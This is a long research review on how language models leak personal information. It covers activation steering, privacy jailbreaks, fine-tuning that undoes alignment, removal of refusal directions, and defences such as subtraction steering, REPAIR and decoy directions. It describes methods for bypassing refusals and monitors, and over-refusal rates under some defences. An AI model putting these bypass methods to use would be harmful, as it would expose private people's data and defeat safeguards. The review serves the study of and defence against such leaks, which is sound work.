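A model without alignment training has no privacy refusals, yet it may almost never write a phone number stored in its weights. Steering can make it more likely to do so. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues describe UniLeak, a method that adds vectors to such models' activations to make them write more personal information about anyone. The researchers don't ask about a particular person. They have the models generate thousands of texts from almost no prompt, then search these for email addresses, phone numbers and names that also appear in the training data.

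### Why comparing two sets of prompts fails

Arditi and colleagues could get a refusal direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. But models rarely output personal information, and few prompts reliably produce it.

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Say that being about to write a phone number adds a vector d to the activation, and that this happens after 3% of the prompts in one set and none in the other. The difference between the two averages then contains only 0.03d. It also contains chance differences between the prompts. If s is the typical spread of one entry of the activation, and each set has n prompts, the chance error in that entry is about

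s√(2/n)

With 128 prompts in each set, this is 0.125s. If the entries of d are about as large as s, the error is four times the signal. Making the two equal would take over 2,000 prompts in each set, and any systematic difference between the sets would remain.

Marchyok and colleagues tried a version of the contrast on 400 records from text that a model had written itself. For each record, they took the activation where the model had been most confident of writing it and subtracted the activation where it had been least confident. Adding this difference before the same record mostly changed the record's probability very little, and lowered it in nearly half of the cases. They blame the lack of a proper opposite, since almost any ordinary text can lead to an email address a few words later. But this test used a separate vector for each record, and averaging the vectors might have cancelled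 some of the noise, so it's weaker evidence against contrasts in general.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives another reason to expect difficulty in building a vector when leaks are rare. In three chat models, the strongest steering vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce the target behaviour. It wasn't enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the text. A model that rarely leaks offers few such moments to record. A contrast is easier to build when leaks are common. *The Model's Tell* (2026) built one from prompts that all tried to extract protected text from a model's context, comparing those that succeeded with those that failed.

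### Learning a direction from the model's own text

UniLeak needs only examples of personal information, with no opposite. The researchers let a model write 200,000 texts, then use pattern matching and a name-recognition program to mark every token that belongs to an email address, a phone number or a name. Nobody checks whether the records are real, so the method needs no access to the training data. The researchers then look for a vector v that makes the marked tokens more probable, by adjusting v in small steps to lower

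−Σ lᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, v)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and lᵢ is 1 if the token belongs to a record of the chosen type and 0 otherwise. This is the usual training loss, except that only tokens with lᵢ = 1 count, and the weights stay fixed while v changes. For example, if a text contains Dagny Worrell's phone number, only the number itself counts towards the loss for a phone-number vector.

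The program adds the vectors at the start of a text, and the attention heads carry the change to later tokens. When the researchers added the vectors at every token, the output became repetitive and nonsensical.

A vector learned this way could work without improving the model's memory at all. The chance that a model writes Dagny Worrell's number in a given text is roughly

P(it starts a phone number) × P(the number is hers, given that it starts one)

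If the product is one in 400,000, her number has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 texts. If steering makes the model start twice as many phone numbers, that chance rises to 63%, even though the second factor hasn't changed.

One test suggests that this is a large part of what happens. Marchyok and colleagues kept the number of marked examples fixed and varied the share that were real training records. A higher share didn't consistently produce a better vector, and the best result came when only 25% were real. The vector therefore seems to capture something common to real and invented records.

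### What steering recovered

The experiment used three open-weight models: GPT-Neo with 125 million weights, Phi-2 with 2.7 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on part of either the Enron email archive or TREC, a collection of about 174,000 emails from World Wide Web Consortium mailing lists. The three models, two collections and three types of record give 18 comparisons between steered and unsteered output.

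They ran all 18 with each of two starting points. In plain sampling, the model starts from only a marker that opens a text. The other method uses very short prompts from *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which selected them on a different model because they produced a lot of varied personal information. Each method generated 200,000 texts, and the score was the number of different records that matched the training data.

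Steering raised the score in 15 of the 18 comparisons with plain sampling and in 12 of the 18 with optimised prompts. The largest gains were in names from the Enron emails, with 7,310 more for Phi-2 and 13,399 more for Llama. Keum and colleagues counted 163,420 different names in what appears to be the same portion of the archive. By that count, steering raised the share of names recovered from Llama from about 24% to 32%.

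Names are also the easiest records to match by luck. According to *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), some of the names that software finds in the Enron emails are only first names, and any language model can produce a name like "Sarah" without training on those emails. Results from differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each example's effect on the model, also suggest that names are easier to guess. Plain sampling from a GPT-Neo model trained this way on Enron still matched 7,046 names, about a third as many as with ordinary training, but only 91 email addresses, under 4% as many. The model may have learned some of those names from many different emails, which this kind of training allows, but many are probably guesses.

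The gains for contact details are better evidence. On Phi-2 trained on Enron, adding steering to plain sampling raised the number of email addresses from 4,841 to 6,542 and phone numbers from 2,299 to 3,506. Elsewhere the gains were often tiny. One of the 15 successes was a rise from 143 phone numbers to 144, and another was from 2,428 email addresses to 2,442. When Keum and colleagues ran plain sampling on their own copies of GPT-Neo and Phi-2, their totals for contact details differed from these plain-sampling totals by 1 to 49 records, so gains this small could easily be chance.

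Steering also lowered the score in nine comparisons. Eight of them were:

| Model and emails | Record type | Starting point | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Enron | Email addresses | Plain sampling | 7,944 | 4,472 |
| Llama 3 8B, Enron | Phone numbers | Plain sampling | 3,330 | 1,709 |
| GPT-Neo, TREC | Phone numbers | Plain sampling | 135 | 133 |
| GPT-Neo, Enron | Email addresses | Optimised prompts | 2,363 | 2,152 |
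| GPT-Neo, Enron | Phone numbers | Optimised prompts | 2,040 | 2,014 |
| GPT-Neo, TREC | Names | Optimised prompts | 4,399 | 4,193 |
| Phi-2, TREC | Names | Optimised prompts | 4,400 | 4,161 |
| Llama 3 8B, TREC | Names | Optimised prompts | 8,071 | 7,419 |

The ninth was email addresses from Llama trained on TREC, again with optimised prompts.

Marchyok and colleagues describe the overall effect as consistent, but this seems inconsistent with the first two rows. Steering reduced the number of contact details recovered from the largest model by nearly half. With optimised prompts on the same model and emails, steering increased the number of email addresses recovered from 11,140 to 12,186 and phone numbers from 4,078 to 4,766, so the effect depends on how the text begins. Repetition may explain the drop, because the score counts each record once. A steered model that writes more email addresses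 but keeps repeating the same few hundred would score lower.

The score also leaves out invented records. The researchers could pick out the real ones because they had the training data, but an outsider would not have it. If steering doubled the number of email addresses a model wrote and raised the number of real ones by 35%, the share that were real would fall by about a third. The published results don't include this share.

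### Records that only steering found

A method that recovers no more records than another can still be useful for auditing a model before release if it finds different ones. Marchyok and colleagues compared the phone numbers that five methods recovered from Phi-2 trained on Enron. Four of the methods used the two starting points with and without steering, and the fifth was an older method that starts from an empty prompt. Each method was the only one to recover between 1% and 13% of the numbers. They call the records found by steering "largely distinct", but "partly distinct" would be closer given these low percentages.

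Any two runs will find somewhat different records because the sampling is random. The empty-prompt method works almost exactly like plain sampling, so comparing the two helps to judge how much this randomness matters. The unsteered methods overlapped more with one another than with the steered ones, so steering probably changed which records came out. The most striking case was email addresses from Phi-2 trained on Enron, where steering with optimised prompts found 1,457 addresses that no other method did.

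The earlier experiment by Keum and colleagues shows that an auditor can find more leaks by combining methods. On GPT-Neo trained on Enron, plain sampling found 2,477 email addresses. Adding the empty-prompt method found 239 more, while adding optimised prompts instead found 635 more. All three together found 3,250, which is 29% more than the best of them alone, though they also generated three times as much text. An audit that relies on one method will therefore tend to understate what a model can leak. It makes sense to include steering in audits of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can use it too. Even the combined total is a minimum, and a phone number that never turned up may still be in the model.

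### Where the change shows inside the model

A vector added at the first layer alone worked about as well as vectors added at every layer, and vectors at later layers did much worse. This comparison used email addresses from Phi-2 trained on TREC, where steering had raised the score only from 835 to 846, so the differences between layers are based on few records.

To trace the effect of steering through later layers, Marchyok and colleagues examined 10,000 passages that Phi-2 had continued with a person's name. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. With or without steering, the first token of the name gained little probability before about layer 20. Steering raised its probability slightly in the remaining layers. Much of the increase came through the attention heads of one layer near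 the end, which had not been the largest contributor before steering.

The researchers conclude that steering amplifies signals already in the model and doesn't create new ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the test could hardly have shown anything else, because it used only passages where the unsteered model also wrote a name. The names also came from TREC, where steering added 102 records with plain sampling and lost 239 with optimised prompts. The large gains on Enron might have a different cause.

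In a second analysis, the researchers took records that only steering or only plain sampling had recovered, and compared the model's activation just before it wrote each record with its activation at the same point in the original email. For contact details in Phi-2, the similarity was between 1% and 54% higher with steering than with plain sampling. In GPT-Neo it was only 1% to 6% higher. Steering may therefore bring some models closer to the state in which they learned a record, which would help them recall it as well as write more records in general.

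Subtracting the same vectors reduced leakage from GPT-Neo. Using them to permanently change a model's weights could increase leakage without steering at run time, although less reliably.

### What may not carry over to chat models

These models had recently been trained on the emails, usually for four epochs, and many of the records were repeated. Keum and colleagues examined the contact details that only one method recovered from GPT-Neo. Most of those from Enron appeared 6 to 10 times in the training data, and most of those from TREC appeared 11 to 50 times.

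The number of times a record appears in training data greatly affects whether a model can complete it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then prompted each model with the text that preceded them. Llama 3.2 1B completed 16% of the records inserted five times, 64% of those inserted ten times and 95% of those inserted twenty times. Gemma 3 1B completed almost none at ten repetitions and 62% at fifty. In a repeat of the test using the same 50 records at every level, Gemma 2 2B completed none after one appearance and 98% after fifty. Rates from one deliberately trained model are therefore weak evidence about another, and weaker still about a chat model whose training data included Dagny Worrell's web page once among billions of others.

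Chat models do hold some memorised text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) cites work in which further training bypassed the alignment of production models and made them reproduce training data. But UniLeak's vectors have not been tested on a model that refuses, and they are not specific to a chosen person. If someone removed a chat model's refusal, added a phone-number vector and asked for Dagny Worrell's number, the model would be more likely to give a phone number, but nothing in the vector's training would favour her number over an invented one.

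A vector can also raise leakage in a chat model without drawing on memorized information. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), adding a single privacy-related direction to Llama 3.1 raised its leakage rate from 24.1% to 47.4% on a contextual privacy benchmark, which tests whether a model shares information in inappropriate contexts. A model can fail such a test by revealing details from the prompt, so the increase is not evidence that steering recovers personal information from the weights.

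## Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Someone who wants personal information from a chat model doesn't have to steer it. They can word the request so that the model answers anyway, which is a prompt-based jailbreak, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Each route changes a different part of the same computation. If θ stands for the weights and p for the prompt, the activations x at any layer depend on both:

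x = f(θ, p)

A jailbreak changes p and fine-tuning changes θ. Steering leaves both alone and changes x while the model runs.

### Access, cost and reuse

| | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A chat window for handwritten prompts; the weights of some model for gradient-based search | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | The weights, and software that can edit activations |
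| Main cost | Anything from one message to a very long automatic search | Training examples and a training run | Labelled replies to build the vector, then trials of different strengths |
| What changes | The text the model reads | The weights, in a lasting copy | The activations, during that run only |
| Reuse | Some wordings work for many requests, others for one | One run serves all later questions | One vector serves many people, perhaps for only one kind of question |
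| Effect on answers | Disguised wording can confuse a small model | Behaviour can change well beyond refusals | Strong steering makes the text incoherent |
| What the provider of a hosted model can see | Prompts and replies | The uploaded examples, then prompts and replies | Little to look for, since customers generally can't edit activations |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can prompt, fine-tune or steer it without the developer seeing what they do. With a closed model, outsiders can only use prompts and, where the provider offers it, fine-tuning.

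Developing some jailbreaks also requires white-box access. In *PIG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for effective prompts using an open-weight model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the reply. They then sent the successful prompts to closed models. Someone with only a chat window can therefore use prompts that somebody else found with access to a different model's weights.

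Steering does not always take less work than prompting or fine-tuning. Nakka and colleagues present it as a way to avoid computationally intensive prompting. Training all their probes took less than two minutes, but they first had to collect and label replies. Testing 66 settings on the 769 people in Llama 2 7B's test group required another 50,754 replies. The best setting also differed between models, so a new model needs a new search, though one reply per person may be enough after that.

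The effort a jailbreak takes varies even more. A handwritten one may need a single message. The search in *PIG* could run for 500 rounds of 512 candidate wordings each, or 256,000 for one request, but it stopped as soon as a reply contained something that looked like the requested information. On weaker models it often stopped early.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Nakka and colleagues ran no prompt-based attack on the people and questions they used to test steering, so we can't tell from the 81.7% disclosure rate for Llama 2 7B whether steering works better or worse than a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues reported success rates of over 90% on the same model, but for bank account numbers and similar details that they had placed in the model's instructions. Nakka's later jailbreak study tested different models, mostly on people from an email archive.

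UniLeak did compare steering with optimised prompts on the same models, but those models had no refusals to get past.

A useful comparison would apply steering, prompting and fine-tuning to the same chat model, using the same questions about the same people, the same number of replies per person and the same judge. It would have to count correct answers separately from disclosures, because a method that removes more refusals may only produce more guesses.

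### Privacy jailbreaks

Haoran Li and colleagues attacked ChatGPT's privacy refusals in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023). Wang and colleagues reran a direct-prompt method from that work alongside ten general jailbreaks and their own method. The general jailbreaks included translating the request, putting it in code or a cipher, nesting it in a story, and showing the model examples of compliant answers.

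The first test made 560 requests for details, such as addresses and identity numbers, that were in the system prompt. The model only had to repeat what it could read, so this tested its refusals and not its memory. The success of each jailbreak differed greatly between models. Translation succeeded on 98.6% of requests to Mistral 7B and on none to Llama 2 7B. Cipher prompts succeeded on 74.3% of requests to GPT-4o. On Llama 2 7B they eliminated refusals, but only 0.4% of requests succeeded, probably because the smaller model couldn't follow the cipher.

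The optimised prompts did best overall, succeeding on 97.1% of requests to GPT-4o and 85.7% of requests to Claude 3.5. When the system prompt also told the model to follow privacy policies, the rates fell to 77.1% and 31.4%. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

The same test shows that refusal counts can be misleading. With the optimised prompts and no privacy instruction, 77.1% of Llama 2 7B's replies counted as refusals, yet every request counted as a success. Some replies presumably included both an apology and the number. A monitor that searches replies for refusal phrases would have missed those disclosures.

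Wang and colleagues' second test is closer to the steering experiment, because they asked the models for email addresses they might have memorised from the Enron archive. With no examples in the prompt, the optimised jailbreak reduced refusals to zero on all four open-weight models, but none of them gave a correct address.

Adding five examples to the prompt changed the results.

| Model | Direct prompt: refused | Direct prompt: correct | Optimised prompt: refused | Optimised prompt: correct |
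|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 12.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna 7B | 9% | 47% | 0% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 29.5% | 0% | 41% |

Correct answers increased most on the two models that had refused most. On Llama 2 7B, the direct prompt got an answer for 23% of requests and a correct answer for 12.5%, so 54% of its answers were correct. The optimised prompt got an answer every time, and 62.5% were correct. The optimised prompt therefore seems to have worked mainly by removing refusals, with a smaller gain in accuracy. The share of answers that were correct also rose modestly for Vicuna, from 52% to 57%, and for Llama 3, from 32% to 41%. Mistral is the exception, because its share roughly doubled, from 23% to 47%. These shares assume that no reply counted as a refusal contained a correct address, which the first test makes doubtful.

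Even the 62.5% figure isn't evidence that the model memorized the addresses, because five examples can be enough to reveal a company's pattern for email addresses. The study didn't test a model that had never seen the addresses, so it couldn't measure how often such guesses are right.

### Prompts can also supply a cue

A prompt can give the model the text that surrounded a fact in its training data, which a refusal vector may not do. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tested such prompts on models without refusals. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the right email address 16% of the time on average when prompted with the text that had preceded it in the training data. About 4% of the phone numbers it produced were correct. Longer extracts worked better. The smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B gave 96 correct email addresses after 50 tokens of context and almost twice as many after 200.

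An outsider rarely has the text that came just before a private phone number, and anyone who has it probably has the number too. This method is therefore more useful to an auditor with the training data than to an outsider.

A stranger who doesn't mind whose information comes out can extract some with near-empty prompts. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, 5,000 such prompts drew an average of 374 different real Enron email addresses from GPT-J, but they could not target a chosen person.

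The steering experiment used the same plain question for everyone and identified each person only by name. Its factuality rates might have been higher if the question had also mentioned the person's employer or home town, since context can help the model recall facts. But context can also make guessing easier, so a study that combined steering with more detailed prompts would need the controls for guessing even more.

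### Breaking a production model's chat behaviour

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction from a commercial chat model, which did not work by persuading the model to answer a question. The researchers began with nine open models whose training data was public. They prompted each with short snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the output for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. Between 0.2% and 1.4% of the output was memorised.

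In the same kind of test, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed to have memorised almost nothing and looked 50 times more private than any earlier model the researchers had measured. They suspected that chat training was hiding the memorised text, and found a type of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and produce ordinary web text. It then reproduced training data 150 times as often as before. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for $200, and estimated that further queries could produce over ten times as many.

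OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They would have missed any memorised passage outside that collection.

This is strong evidence that a model can appear to protect privacy in normal use while its weights still hold a great deal of training text. It also shows that refusals are only part of what prevents the model from disclosing that text. A chat model replies to the user rather than continuing a web page, so it rarely recites one. A user who gets the model to stop replying in this way can expose memorised text without encountering a refusal.

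The attack had two limits that steering doesn't share. Nobody could use it to target Dagny Worrell, because an attacker couldn't control what text the model produced. It also worked on only one of the production models the team tested, and OpenAI had 90 days to respond before publication. A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

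### Fine-tuning and the return of memorised text

Further training can undo the same chat behaviour. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT in 2024 to weaken its alignment. They used OpenAI's public service and needed no access to the weights. The fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned earlier. Because it was a separate copy of the model, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary users of ChatGPT could have got the same text.

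Cooper considers the general point well established but disputes the headline results of a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on an author's books, then asked for passages from books they had left out of the fine-tuning. They reported that a model could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every match of five or more consecutive words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

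The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the missing passages, which could reveal some of the wording, and the paper had no control for chance matches. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, as real extraction. Cooper also co-wrote the paper by Nasr and colleagues that used the 50-token minimum, so the critique comes from a researcher who has worked with that standard. But the objection to five-word matches is valid even without that minimum.

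Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation when many texts are generated. In Cooper's example, 100 attempts at each of a book's 300 excerpts produce 30,000 texts. If an ordinary five-word phrase has a 1 in 3,000 chance of appearing in each text by luck, it is almost certain to appear at least once (99.995%, by the earlier formula for repeated tries), and the metric would then count it as memorised.

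Phone numbers are far shorter than 50 tokens, so a length rule would reject all of them, including those the model had memorised. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a match is by chance. If a model can guess the area code but not the last seven digits, 30,000 random attempts have about a 0.3% chance of producing Dagny Worrell's number. One match on a number chosen in advance would therefore be decent evidence of memorisation.

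ReGap remains the clearest fine-tuning result for personal information. It recovered more email addresses only from the model that had learned them, which had been deliberately trained on them. Neither ReGap nor the book experiments show how much a fine-tuned commercial model would recall about a private person.

Of the three methods, fine-tuning gives results that are the easiest to misread, because the training examples can teach the model the answers. If they include a company's staff list, the model may learn the company's address pattern and apply it to people it has never encountered. A steering vector built from refusals can carry less of this information, though it could still push the model towards a common answer.

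### Whether prompts and steering work in the same way

Prompts and steering could both end a refusal by weakening the same internal signal, or a prompt could stop the model from recognising that there is anything to refuse. Research on harmful requests suggests that both happen. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) builds on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal, at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks the harmfulness direction stays active while the refusal direction does not.

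Ifebi and colleagues translated or rewrote 385 harmful requests in 18 languages and tested them on three open-weight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain translation succeeded about 8% of the time in languages with a lot of training text, such as French, and over 70% of the time in languages with much less.

They treat refusal as a threshold. If h is the activation after the instruction and r̂ the refusal direction, the model refuses when

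r̂·h > τ

In Turkish, Hindi and other languages in the middle of the range, linear probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the model complied. The model had apparently encoded the harm, but too little of that signal reached the refusal direction to pass the threshold. When the researchers wrote languages such as Korean in Latin letters, the harmfulness signal itself collapsed, leaving little to trigger a refusal.

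Steering against the refusal direction lowers r̂·h directly, so it resembles the first kind of failure much more than the second. If rewording a prompt and steering both act on the same threshold, their effects should also add up. Suppose τ is 1 and a request about Corin Aldbury, the invented television chef, gives an r̂·h of 1.5. Rewording the prompt lowers this to 1.2, and so does mild steering, so the model still refuses when either is used alone. Together they lower it to 0.9, and the model answers. A developer who tested each method separately would overestimate how reliably the model refuses.

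The evidence for this account has gaps. A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use, and the threshold simplifies a process that may involve several directions. The success rates count any coherent reply that a safety classifier didn't label a refusal, including useless ones. All the requests were harmful ones, and a model may use different features to recognise requests for personal information, as the low similarity between some kinds of refusal suggests.

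Steering and translating the prompt may also differ in how they affect the model's recall of personal information. If Dagny Worrell's only web page is in English, asking about her in Zulu might get past the refusal but make her phone number harder for the model to retrieve. Steering lets the question stay in English, which could make the answers more accurate even where the disclosure rates are the same. But strong steering can damage recall too, and only an experiment with both methods could show which one damages it more.

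### Phone numbers given out in ordinary use

Chatbots also disclose personal information even when no one is attacking them. In May 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Eileen Guo on chatbots giving out people's real phone numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals.

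A correct number can come from a web search run while answering, from the model's weights, or from a made-up number that happens to belong to someone. Each source calls for a different remedy, and only recall from the weights is the kind of disclosure that steering is supposed to bring out. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports a real risk of leaks when Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, is asked for people's birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. If the model is run without search, correct answers would have to come from its weights or from guessing.

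A case from Spain shows how hard it can be to find the cause in a commercial product. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reported on a man who, between August and October, received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. People wanted, among other things, a refund from an online pharmacy, a used mountain bike and a delivery of mangoes. When he could find out where they had got his number, it was mostly from Google's Gemini Flash and in one case from ChatGPT.

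Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about why the chatbots produced the number. The engineer has had it since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought it could have appeared on business pages that later became training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested the models may have made it up, because they don't choose digits evenly and can produce the same combination repeatedly. Google also called it a possible hallucination.

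The repetition rules out the model inventing numbers uniformly at random. Suppose people in Spain contacted a million made-up numbers in those three months, drawn uniformly from 100 million possibilities. The chance that any number would get eight contacts is less than one in a billion. Something made this number much more likely than others, but either memorization or an uneven choice of digits would have that effect.

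The other evidence is mixed. An ordinary web search for the number returned nothing, which counts somewhat against live search as the cause, although a page can disappear or be missing from one index. If the models had memorized the number as a former owner's, that might explain calls for one business, but not for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. To explain all three, the models would have had to memorize it as a more general example of a business contact. Products from two companies gave the same number, which is consistent with a shared source on the web. However, similar training text could also have made both models likely to generate similar digits, and only one case from ChatGPT was confirmed.

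To test whether the number depends on the business, researchers could turn search off and ask each model for the phone numbers of invented shops. If the models still gave the number, they would not be recalling those shops' details, but they could have memorised it from elsewhere. The companies could check by searching their training data for it.

A privacy refusal would probably not have helped, because the users had asked for the number of a pharmacy or a shop, which a model should normally give. Nothing in those requests suggested the answer would be a private person's mobile number. One message also disclosed the sender's health concerns, along with a name and photograph, to a stranger.

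## Defences that change activations, training or stored data

A company that hosts a chat model controls the program that runs it, so it can use steering as a defence. Developers can also train refusals that are harder to remove, or try to keep personal information out of the weights. Some of these defences stop working once someone downloads the model.

### Steering away from disclosure

Adding UniLeak's vectors to a model's activations makes it write more personal information. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the activations of GPT-Neo, the smallest of their three models, and again counted the real records it wrote.

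| Record type and starting point | TREC: normal | TREC: subtracted | Enron: normal | Enron: subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, plain sampling | 716 | 677 | 2,428 | 2,174 |
| Phone numbers, plain sampling | 135 | 124 | 1,957 | 1,767 |
| Names, plain sampling | 4,017 | 3,090 | 21,651 | 18,089 |
| Email addresses, optimised prompts | 741 | 627 | 2,363 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, optimised prompts | 137 | 45 | 2,040 | 0 |
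| Names, optimised prompts | 4,399 | 1,951 | 21,884 | 366 |

The near-zero results for Enron are misleading because the steered model wrote degenerate text in response to those prompts. For the other nine tests, the paper reports between 9 and 3,562 fewer records, although the smallest drop in its table is 11. With plain sampling, subtraction removed only 5% to 23% of the records. The researchers judged text quality from examples and did not test whether the model could still give a phone number when it should, such as that of a mayor's office.

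Other defences protect information that the user has given the model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may mention private details that the final answer leaves out. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) compared activations from before the model began reasoning, in cases where the reasoning then leaked such details and cases where it didn't. It used the difference to steer the last layer away from leaking, and tested this on 2,912 scenarios with simulated user data.

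Steering reduced the share of reasoning texts with a leak from 72.7% to 59.5% on QwQ-32B (a relative reduction of 18%), from 38.5% to 31.6% on Llama 3.1 8B (18%), and from 7.7% to 5.3% on a small DeepSeek model (31%). The DeepSeek result is the least impressive because that model leaked little to begin with and scored only about 0.11 out of 1 for useful answers. Llama's usefulness score fell by 6%, while QwQ's rose slightly.

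An assistant may also need to follow rules set by its user. Suppose Dagny Worrell, the invented dentist, lets her assistant give a hotel her phone number but not her allergies. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, found that small open-weight models often did not follow such a policy when it was only in the prompt. In cases where the policy should have changed an answer to a refusal, Gemma 3 4B made the same choice with the policy as without it 74% of the time.

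The REPAIR method uses probes to select attention heads, as Nakka and colleagues did, and takes a majority vote among them on whether the model should answer. If the vote is to refuse, REPAIR replaces those heads' outputs with their average outputs from correct refusals. If the vote is to answer, it adds a vector that points away from refusal, because replacing the outputs could erase a phone number the model is supposed to give.

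The researchers tested three models with four policies each. Over-refusal is the share of permitted requests that the model refuses, and over-sharing is the share of forbidden requests that it answers.

| | Policy in the prompt only | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 5.9–75.6% | 4.7–34.5% |
| Over-sharing | 2.4–40.8% | 1.5–14.0% |

REPAIR didn't improve every result. On Qwen 7B, for example, over-sharing rose slightly under two of the four policies. At the worst over-sharing rate, the model still answered 14% of forbidden requests.

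A defensive vector may also transfer between related models. *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) steered 12 models towards protecting privacy, and reports that the method transfers between language models and image-reading models from the same source. An attacker's vector might transfer in the same way.

### Why these defences don't survive a download

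All of these methods are part of the program that runs the model. The host's program computes x − v, where x is an activation and v is a leakage vector, and the customer cannot stop it. Someone who downloads the weights runs their own program and can leave out that step.

A developer could build the subtraction into the published weights, but that would be easy to undo, because

(x − v) + v = x

The attacker would need a good estimate of v, which UniLeak's method can compute from text the model generates. Removing a direction is harder to reverse, because the lost component differs from one activation to the next. Even then, further training could make the model use another direction.

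Subtracting UniLeak's vectors had very different effects depending on how the text began, so a host could not rely on this defence without testing it on many kinds of prompt.

### Training refusals to survive the removal of a direction

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs a defence built into them. Most recent work aims to stop people from permanently removing the refusal direction, an edit often called abliteration. Public tools automate this edit. The studies below test it on harmful requests, not on requests for personal information.

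One reason the edit works so well may be that models learn to refuse in nearly the same words every time. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links this to a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses substantially. For the first words of the refusals in a training set, it is

1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common first word)

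Labunets trained copies of a model with 1 billion weights to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different first words. The stable rank, which measures this variety, is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if 16 different first words are equally common. The more varied the first words, the fewer refusals disappeared when Labunets removed a single direction. Labunets didn't test removing several directions, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

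Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to refuse at greater length, by giving a neutral overview of the topic, then refusing, then explaining why. After abliteration, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, while the ordinary versions refused 14% to 21%. The attack also did more damage to these models' other abilities. On Llama 2 7B, 11% of the replies were no longer coherent.

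This format could itself disclose private information. A neutral overview of phishing reveals little, but if someone asks whether Corin Aldbury, the invented television chef, is gay, an overview of his life might mention his husband before the refusal begins.

A more direct defence is to attack the model during training. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from randomly chosen layers and tokens while training the model to refuse anyway. After this training, the rate of harmful answers when the direction was removed fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama 2 7B.

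The training can also make a model refuse too much. Llama 3 8B was tested on harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. It refused 20% of them when the direction was never removed during training, 28.5% when the direction was removed half of the time, and 49.5% when it was removed at every opportunity.

### Hiding the direction

Other defences try to make the attacker remove the wrong direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) changes a few little-used units so that harmful requests also produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests then finds mostly this decoy.

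For example, suppose the real refusal signal is (1, 0) and the decoy is (0, 5). The attacker measures their sum, (1, 5), whose cosine similarity with the real refusal direction is 1/√26, or about 0.2. By the earlier formula, removing the measured direction leaves √(1 − 0.2²), or about 98%, of the real refusal signal.

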